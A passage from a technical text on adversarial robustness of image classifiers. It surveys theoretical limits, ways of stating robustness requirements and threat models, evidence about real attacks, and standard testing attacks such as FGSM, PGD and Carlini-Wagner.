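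Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows it for real photographs. A customer who asks for a "stable" system therefore has to specify all three before anyone could prove that the request can or cannot be met.

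Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator produces every image from a list of d random numbers, much as image-generating networks do. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that a small change to the random numbers changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class contains more than half the images, a perturbation of size 2L is enough to change any classifier's answer on at least 83% of them. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, this perturbation is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000, so the result is alarming only if natural images vary in a great many independent ways.

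The same assumption implies that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, then at least 81% of images each have a perturbation of size 2L that changes both classifiers' answers. Two accurate classifiers must have nearly the same boundary, which could explain transfer even without fragile patterns in the data.

### A problem in which accuracy conflicts with robustness

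Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two parts:

- one strong feature, equal to the correct class 95% of the time and to the other class 5% of the time;
- 150,528 weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 plus a tiny shift of 0.0077 towards the correct class.

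Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging them all cancels the noise, and the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0155 can move every weak feature by twice its shift, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The average then has the correct sign only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

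No way of combining the strong feature with the weak ones avoids the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must sometimes rely on the weak features over the strong one, and an attacker can exploit this. If the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most (0.95/0.05) × δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data can't help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. In real tasks, the size of the trade-off depends on how much of the accuracy comes from weak features, which researchers have to measure.

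### Stable networks of another size

The theorems so far apply to any classifier, including a perfect one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, study problems for which a stable and accurate network exists but has a different size from the one the developer chose. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks with a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed number of layers and a fixed width for each layer. For any such architecture and any perturbation size, they construct classification problems in which three things are very likely to be true together:

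- some network with this architecture classifies all the training and validation examples correctly;
- for every network with this architecture, a tiny perturbation, the same for all the affected examples, causes errors on at least q of them;
- a network with other dimensions classifies all the examples correctly and is also stable.

The construction resembles the conflict between strong and weak features. The true class depends on the first input value, alternating between 0 and 1 in bands that narrow as that value approaches zero. In the examples, the second value is a tiny number, δ, for one class and 0 for the other. A small network can classify the examples perfectly using only the second value, but an attacker can erase the difference by changing that value by δ.

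The network must then use the bands to classify the examples. Along a straight line, a ReLU network's output consists of straight segments, each of which can cross the threshold between the two classes at most once. A network with hidden layers of widths N₁, N₂ and N₃ has at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)(N₃ + 1) segments. If the examples fall in many more bands than the network has segments, it must get some of them wrong, but a network with enough segments can fit all the bands.

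For these problems, adversarial training of the same architecture can't produce a network that is both stable and accurate. More training data doesn't help either, because it adds bands. But the theorem applies only when the training and validation sets together contain at least

C × max(1/p³, [q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)(N₃ + 1)]^(3/2))

examples, where p is the allowed probability that the result fails and C is a constant. For three hidden layers of width 100, the product of the widths plus one is 101³, or 1,030,301. Raised to the power 3/2, it is about 1.05 billion, even when q = 1. The conditions in the proof require C to be about 4 million, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ examples, in order to guarantee that a single one of them is vulnerable. ImageNet, the collection on which developers train many image classifiers, has somewhat over a million images in its usual version.

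The stable alternative is also of limited use, because the theorem guarantees its stability in every direction only up to a perturbation of size (Cm/p)⁻⁴, where m is the size of the larger of the two data sets. For the network above, this is less than 10⁻⁸⁷, while one brightness level is about 0.004. The theorem proves that an architecture can force a choice between accuracy and stability on a problem where both are possible, but not that this happens on any practical data set. It also doesn't show that smaller data sets are safe, because the sample condition is sufficient but not necessary.

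*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a more quantitative result on network size. It considers N training examples with d values each and partly random labels. If a network with P parameters fits the labels closely enough to capture some of the randomness, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(Nd/P). Roughly N parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit needs about N × d. For the 60,000 MNIST training digits, that is 47 million parameters instead of 60,000. The rule assumes that the data show concentration of measure. Real images vary in far fewer than d independent ways, so they probably need fewer parameters. The result agrees with Nakkiran's finding that fitting wrong labels makes a network unstable. A larger network makes a smooth fit possible, but ordinary training may still not find it.

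Even at a fixed size, stability can depend on very small differences in the weights. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues describes a 2023 theorem about two perfectly accurate networks with the same architecture. Only one is robust, yet their weights can be arbitrarily close together. Showing that a network is stable therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain stable after a little retraining.

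### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Proving that a good network exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that for some training sets, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists but can't be computed reliably. For any algorithm, even a randomized one, the probability of failing to compute that network's outputs on the training examples can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. For three hidden layers of width 100, this result requires only about 3.1 million examples.

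The difficulty comes from rounding. A computer can read a number such as 1/3 to any number of digits, but never exactly. Two training sets may agree on every digit that an algorithm has read and still require different networks. The theorem holds even if the algorithm can choose its precision while it runs. However, it concerns specially constructed training sets and doesn't show how often the problem occurs with real ones.

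Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, prove a more detailed result for reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, as a magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner does. They construct collections of well-behaved problems for which accurate networks provably exist. Up to a certain number of correct digits, an algorithm can compute such a network from a limited amount of training data. An algorithm can also reach a higher accuracy, but no fixed amount of data is always enough. Beyond that accuracy, no algorithm can reliably compute the network.

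Reconstruction also has a simpler conflict between accuracy and stability. Suppose two very different images, one with a small tumour and one without, would give almost the same measurements. A network can reconstruct both correctly only if its output changes greatly when the measurements change slightly, so a stable network must get at least one of them wrong. Avoiding this conflict requires knowing that such pairs don't occur among the images of interest.

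Colbrook, Antun and Hansen give an algorithm that constructs provably stable networks, which they call FIRENETs. They assume that the images have a simple structure, as natural images approximately do, and that the scanner's measurements distinguish such images from one another. The stability comes from building the networks around this explicit assumption about the images rather than from more training. The networks' error shrinks exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise and by how well the image fits the assumed structure.

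### Convolutional networks before training

A separate line of work studies networks with random weights, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks of any constant depth have adversarial examples. It did not show how to find them, and the perturbations were larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, solved both problems for networks with smooth activation functions, which include smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself.

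One argument concerns a network with random weights that chooses between two classes by the sign of a single output. With high probability over the weights, the output at a given input is at most some constant a, the gradient there has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 within that distance. Moving 2a/C downhill lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3, or 4a/3, which is enough to turn a positive output negative. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step changes the sign with a probability of at least 95%.

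For typical inputs with n values, the step is about 1/√n of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. For n = 150,528, 1/√n is 0.26%. This is essentially the smallest distance possible for random weights. The theorem shows that convolutional networks start out fragile, so any stability they end up with has to come from training, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

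### What happens as real images get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the geometric theories on real images. They shrank every image in three collections to several resolutions, so that the number of values changed while the content stayed the same. One collection shows vegetable seeds, another shows dishes of food, and the third consists of AI-generated images, for which the task is to name the generator that made each one.

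They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by enclosing its images in the smallest box aligned with their main directions of variation. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes occupy a vanishingly small fraction of the cube, and that fraction falls as resolution rises. With λ = 0.80, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only for perturbations that change pixel values by about half the full brightness range on average. These estimates are rough, because fitting the box requires more images than it has dimensions. The seed collection has only 300 originals per class, so the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them.

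The theorem therefore makes no useful prediction about these images, which in principle could have become harder to attack at higher resolution but in fact became easier. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions and four options for defence: none, adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal. The table shows how large a perturbation had to be for 90% of attacks to succeed against the most robust network at each resolution. The figures are root-mean-square changes per value (a kind of average), converted here to brightness levels.

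| Task | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Naming the image generator | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Making a network give a particular wrong answer also became easier at higher image resolution. The average targeted attack on the seed classifier needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 2.3 times at 400 by 400.

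"Easier" here means that a smaller change per value is enough to fool the network. A 400 by 400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64 by 64 one, and the total ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. The change per value is closer to what a person would notice, but a fixed ℓ2 budget would have given the opposite trend.

High resolution doesn't force this loss of robustness. A classifier for 256 by 256 images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 by 64. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need to change each value about as much as at the lower resolution. For the seeds, that would be about 6.6 brightness levels instead of 2.2. However, averaging would lose detail, and the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate on unaltered images. Shafahi and colleagues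 had listed reducing the number of dimensions as one way around their limits. The large networks in the experiment were thus less stable than they could have been, which points to their training or design. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

### Why real images may escape the theorems

In the sphere example, a point that crosses the equator belongs to the other class, so the correct classifier changes its answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish a stricter definition, under which an altered input is adversarial only if the classifier gets that altered input wrong. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under this definition. The altered panda meets it because the picture still shows a panda.

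Human vision is the most direct evidence that much greater stability is possible. People easily recognise the altered panda, so at least one system is both accurate and stable on that photograph. People do fall for optical illusions, and their stability doesn't show that a network of practical size can match them. But human stability does conflict with some of the theorems' assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues note that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many independent inputs, small perturbations would fool people too, on any classification task. If people are robust to such perturbations, natural images don't come from a generator of that kind.

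Real classes may also be far apart. If images from different classes always differ by more than 2r, a classifier could resist any perturbation smaller than r by giving each input the class of the nearest possible image. The perturbed input would still be within r of the original image and more than r from every image of another class. Fawzi and colleagues use the same idea to show that any classifier that resists realistic changes of size r, meaning changes that turn one natural image into another, can be converted into one that resists arbitrary changes of size r/2.

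This classifier requires every possible image of each class, but a developer has only a sample. The training image nearest to a new photograph may be far from it and belong to the wrong class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which shows that robust classifiers can exist if each class is confined to a small enough volume and the classes are far enough apart. Their own boxes support the first condition, but they consider the second generally intractable to check for real images. The largest perturbation that a perfect classifier of photographs could withstand therefore remains unknown.

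## Stating which input changes a system must withstand

A testable robustness requirement specifies which input changes matter for the product, who or what can cause them, which outputs are failures and how often the system may fail. A requirement such as "robust to small changes" is too vague to test.

| Kind of change | Who or what can cause it | How to state the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel | Someone who can edit the image file | A norm and a budget ε |
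| Visible patch, such as a sticker | Someone who can reach the scene | Area, position and viewing distance |
| Altered or added object | Someone who can reach the scene | Size, material and whether people still recognise the original object |
| Shift, blur or weather | Nobody in particular | The range that occurs in use |

### Pixels, patches and objects

An attacker who wants to change every pixel by a chosen amount, as in the panda example, has to edit the image after the camera takes it. This is realistic for pictures people upload to a website, but much less so for a camera in a sealed product. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an enemy who could alter images inside a military network could also launch more destructive attacks from there.

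With a patch, the attacker can change part of the image by any amount but must leave the rest alone. Zhang and colleagues designed patches to hide a Jeep from a drone, assuming that the attacker knew everything about the three detection networks. Patches added digitally reduced detection to nearly zero for all three. Printed patches disrupted detection only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A requirement that covers patches therefore needs to state the distances and viewing angles at which the system must work.

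The requirement should also state whether a failure means one wrong frame or a wrong result from the whole system. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a patch that hid a vehicle in 99% of frames would still reveal it about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to track it.

Attackers can also place objects in the scene. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues put metal reflectors one foot wide on vehicles in radar images. A detector's average precision, a score that combines finding vehicles and naming them correctly, fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. The reflectors show up as bright spots, which could prompt a human to look more closely.

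### Shifts, blur and weather

Many failures occur without an attacker. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss moved 1,000 photographs by one pixel and counted how often a network's answer changed. The result depended heavily on how they moved the photographs. When they cropped a square from each photograph and moved the crop by one pixel, one version of the network ResNet50 changed its answer on 14% of images. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the figure was 29%. For another version of ResNet50, trained with different software, the figures were 6% and 20%.

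Azulay and Weiss traced the problem partly to the way networks save computation. A convolutional layer applies the same pattern detector at every position, so moving the image should only move the detector's response. But many layers keep the responses at only some positions, such as every second one. If a detector responds only when a wheel is centred, the next layer receives the response when the wheel is at an even position, but not after the wheel moves by one pixel. One network they tested keeps one position in 60 along each axis, so they expected its output to be exactly unchanged for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

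Newer networks are more stable but still have this weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. They tested DINOv2, a Meta network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. A random one-pixel shift changed the network's answer 2.4% of the time, but for 6.6% of images, at least one of the allowed shifts changed it. With nine-pixel shifts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.8%. Whoever writes a requirement therefore has to state whether its limit applies to the average shift or the worst one.

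Similar failures occur in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer on 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found a similar rate of 16.8% for the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, and larger models in their study were no more stable. In both studies, pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera.

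The definition of failure also matters. In Wani and colleagues' tests, the shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. A tester who compared only the accuracy before and after the shifts would have seen a small drop and missed most of the instability.

The best-known tests for blur, noise and weather come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C collection applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. It measures average performance over these corruptions, whereas robust accuracy measures performance in the worst case.

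Progress on clean images had only partly carried over to corrupted ones. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than the older AlexNet on clean images, but on corrupted images it averaged only 23% fewer.

ImageNet-C has since become less informative about how networks handle unfamiliar inputs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that networks now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. The team created six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, whereas people used to be clearly better than networks. However, nobody had tailored these distortions to a particular network, as an attacker would.

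A developer may not mind that a network has seen fog in training, as long as it can handle the fog its users will encounter. Corruptions familiar from training are therefore still useful in a product test, while artificial ones give some indication of how the product might cope with conditions nobody anticipated.

### What a norm budget captures and misses

A norm budget is precise and covers every combination of changes up to the stated size, including ones nobody has thought of. It also lets developers prove that an answer won't change. It suits cases where an attacker edits files and needs the changes to go unnoticed.

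Norms are a poor fit when a large numerical change looks small to a person. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 224 × 3 = 672 values from one end of the scale to the other. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 norm of √672, or about 26. The panda perturbation, at 0.007 per value, has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7.

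Raising the budget to 26 would cover the shift, but it would also let an attacker turn a square of about 15 by 15 pixels from black to white. On a distant road sign, that could turn a 3 into an 8, and the network would then be right to change its answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes more generally that corruptions can have large norms without changing the correct label.

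A network that is stable within a norm budget isn't reliably stable in bad weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained small networks to recognise traffic signs. In the heaviest simulated rain, an ordinary network got 57.9% right, while one with adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 got 54.0%. Training on images with realistic generated rain raised accuracy to as much as 70.2%. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that a defence designed for an ℓ∞ budget made a network considerably more stable under common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed that defence. Developers therefore have to test the two kinds of stability separately.

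### Describing the attacker

If someone may alter the inputs on purpose, the requirement also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, describe four elements:

- **Goal:** what the attacker wants to achieve, such as getting a fake login page past a filter.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the training data, the input features and the algorithm.
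- **Capability:** what the attacker can change and observe, such as submitting pages and seeing whether the filter blocks them.
- **Strategy:** how the attacker uses this knowledge and capability, for example by building adversarial examples on a substitute network.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that each element should cover the whole system. An attacker may know every weight of a network but not how the product crops and resizes images beforehand. They also found that researchers use "white-box" inconsistently, only sometimes including knowledge of the training data. Listing what the attacker knows about each component is clearer.

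Keeping a network's details secret may offer little protection. Zhang and colleagues attacked a small network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They reduced its accuracy to 8% when they had full knowledge of it, to 10% when they had its training data and design but not its weights, and to 18% when they had neither the data nor the design.

The threat model should also limit input changes according to what the attacker needs to achieve. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that real attackers don't have to make their changes imperceptible. A fake login page, for example, only has to look convincing, because the victim never sees an unaltered version to compare it with.

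### A requirement for a camera that reads speed-limit signs

Suppose a car has a camera that reads speed-limit signs and shows the current limit to the driver. Published measurements can help to set the range of conditions the system must withstand. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a system combining a camera with a laser scanner missed 0.52% of objects in clear weather, 0.72% in fog and 0.27% in heavy snow. The researchers attribute the lower rate in snow to slower driving, which gives the camera more frames of each sign. A requirement for bad weather should therefore also specify the car's speed.

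Testers must not remove difficult images either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a collection of night-time sign images whose creators had discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur. A system that uses a camera in a moving car has to handle such frames.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and regulators or customers may demand stricter ones.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
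| Function | The system shows the speed limit to the driver. It does not control the car. |
| Conditions | Cars pass signs at 50, 80 and 120 km/h in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and low sun. Testers use every frame and report each weather condition separately. |
| Dangerous misreading | The system registers a higher number than the one on the sign. |
| Other failure | The system registers a lower number, or none. |
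| Limits without an attacker | In each weather condition, at most 0.1% of signs cause a dangerous misreading and at most 1% cause another failure. |
| Image shifts | The same limits apply under the worst shift of up to five pixels horizontally and vertically. |
| Attacker's goal and knowledge | The attacker wants drivers to see too high a limit, knows the network's weights and training data, and owns a car of the same model. |
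| Attacker's capability | The attacker can put flat stickers on up to 10% of a sign's face, but cannot touch the target car or its data. |
| Attacker's strategy | The attacker designs stickers using gradients, trial and error, or both. |
| Valid attack | At least 19 of 20 people in a passing car still read the sign correctly. |
| Limit under attack | A test team with these abilities has four weeks to attack 100 signs. At most five of them cause a dangerous misreading. |
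| Excluded | Counterfeit signs and tampering with the car's software, which need other protection. |

Missed signs need a separate limit because they can be dangerous too. If a car enters a 50 km/h zone and the system misses the sign, the display may still show 80.

The permitted failure rate determines how much testing the developer needs. If the true rate of dangerous misreadings were 0.1%, the probability of seeing none in n independent signs would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 signs with no dangerous misreadings, or about 4,740 with one. Showing this separately for each of five weather conditions takes at least 14,975 signs. Many frames of the same sign count as one, because their errors are likely to be related.

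Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on how the car uses the answer. A driver who passes 20 signs a day would see a dangerous misreading about once every 50 days. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, this would happen 2,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for a display that drivers can check against the road, but hardly for a car that sets its own speed.

The worst-case parts of the requirement need different kinds of test. Shifts of up to five pixels give only 11 × 11 = 121 positions, so testers can try them all. They can't try every sticker, and a less skilled team would make the same system look safer, so the requirement specifies the test team's knowledge and time.

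### What real attackers do

A sticker test costs money, so developers may reasonably ask whether anyone attacks systems this way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a talk about the work, they said they had found no evidence of real incidents stemming from adversarial examples.

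They also describe the four layers of defence that a spammer has to get past on Facebook, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack belong mainly to the last layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked them, and the automation layer stops the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

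Their other main case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several of these tricks, all of which take little effort and can be done without computing a gradient.

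Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to cost. An attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and a defender should weigh the likelihood and damage of an attack against the cost of preventing it. Computing time may be a small part of the attacker's cost. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

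Counting queries can be misleading too. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days. A single person who made 608 queries finished in 12 days.

Companies also vary widely in how much access they give outsiders. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems. Only 4.1% reported giving outsiders the access to both model and inputs that a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported conditions that would allow a black-box attack. About 37% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and 16% allowed an unlimited number. Most of the published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed at least 100 queries, which about 29% of respondents allowed. These figures describe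 the access an attacker could use and don't measure how often attacks happen.

### Whether few reports mean few attacks

A lack of reports is weak evidence if victims can't recognise an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how the phishers made their pages, since it is rarely possible to tell from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient. Their sample also contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any attack that left the network confident, as the panda example did.

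Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use. They cite an earlier survey that reported evasion attacks in practice, and warn that the real threat may be greater than their figures suggest. By contrast, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases and argues that many were demonstrations by researchers without malicious intent, or would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

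Recent work has not settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new observations. Such attacks probably take less work than they did in 2022, because AI systems can now write much of the software that an attacker once had to write by hand. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could also replace the gradient with random trial and error.

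The dispute is partly about method. A phisher who blurs a logo to fool a detector has deliberately altered an input to get a wrong answer, whether or not they used a gradient. The developer of a phishing detector should first require it to withstand blurred, cropped and restyled logos, because attackers are known to use them. It is hard to see who would gain from making the speed-limit camera show strangers the wrong limit. Rain, fog and glare affect every driver, so most of the test budget should go to them. The case for also testing with stickers depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

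## Searching for inputs that make a network fail

Once a requirement states which changes a system must withstand, testers look for changes within those limits that make it fail. They can try all 121 ways to shift an image by up to five pixels horizontally and vertically, but they can't try every combination of small changes to pixel values. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, the photograph has 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. Testers therefore use search algorithms, which researchers call attacks.

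Finding an adversarial example proves that the network is unstable near that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is stable there, because the attack may have been too weak. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a network was stable when their attack was too weak.

### Why random noise finds so little

The simplest search adds random noise to an input many times and checks whether the network's answer changes. In *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) tried this on a network that tells aeroplanes from cats with 99.9% accuracy, using images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Noise that changed the pixel values of an aeroplane photograph by up to 0.3 changed the answer in only four of 2,000 attempts (0.2%). For a cat photograph, noise of up to 1.6, more than the whole brightness range, changed the answer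 in only 83 of 2,000 attempts (4.15%). Small perturbations in a well-chosen direction changed the answer for both photographs.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, repeated the comparison on several image collections. They used the gradient to find a small adversarial perturbation for each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one random perturbation changed the network's answer.

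| Test images | Clean accuracy | Vulnerable to the gradient attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

The first three rows show medians across networks that choose between two classes. For traffic signs, a tester using noise twice as large as the adversarial perturbation would have missed the weakness in more than 99% of the vulnerable images.

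Random noise rarely finds these errors because typically only about 1/√n of its length lies along the direction to the decision boundary, where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so noise five times as long as the distance to a flat boundary typically covers only about 9% of that distance. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, the probability that noise crosses it falls exponentially as n grows. They also show that noise would find the errors if the boundary were extremely close to typical images, but such a network would be too sensitive to use.

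Tests with random noise are useful for predicting how a product will cope with a noisy sensor. To estimate the worst case, testers need an attack that changes the input in a direction chosen to make the network fail.

### Following the gradient

A classifier with three inputs is enough to show how such attacks work. It computes the score

s = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.8x₃

and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.1), the score is 0.15 − 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.13, so the answer is A.

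Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The altered input is (0.2, 0.2, 0) and its score is 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.10, so the answer flips to B. If each input instead changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the answer flips only about 5% of the time.

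This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so the single large step taken by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) may miss inputs that make the network fail. FGSM is a good quick check that the test software works and that the gradient gives a useful search direction, but it is a very weak test of robustness on its own.

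Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed as a standard test in 2017, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ)).

Here α is the step size, and the projection P moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With a step size of 0.025, the score in the example falls from 0.13 to 0.0725, then 0.015, then −0.0425, so the answer flips at the third step. After the fourth step, every input has changed by 0.1 and the projection blocks further movement. Testers usually run PGD from several random starting points within the budget, because a search from a single point may get stuck. They normally choose PGD when they have the network's weights and the requirement sets a fixed budget.

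The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It adds the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to a penalty, which remains positive until the network gets the input wrong, and minimises the total. The penalty depends on

Z(correct class) − the largest Z of any other class,

where the Z values, or logits, are the network's raw scores before softmax. As *Strength in Numbers* (2018) notes, this difference is negative exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. In the three-input example, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is about (−0.034, +0.069, −0.055). Its ℓ2 norm is 0.095, compared with 0.173 for the FGSM perturbation. This attack suits testers who want to know how far an input is from the nearest error, and those who suspect that softmax is hiding the gradient.

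### Attacks without the gradient

A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the network. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score from 0.130 to 0.135, so the weight on x₁ is 0.5. Recovering all three weights takes four queries, including one for the unaltered input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,529 queries, so practical attacks change many values at once. SPSA, for example, changes all the values in random directions and estimates the gradient from the resulting changes in the output.

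The Boundary attack needs only the network's final answer, not its scores. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image as long as the answer stays wrong.

Query-based attacks are the right choice when the threat model is an outsider who can submit inputs. Testers should then stay within the number of queries the product would allow. These attacks also help when testers have the weights but don't trust the gradient. For this reason, *REGroup* (2020), which proposes a defence, includes both SPSA and the Boundary attack in its evaluation.

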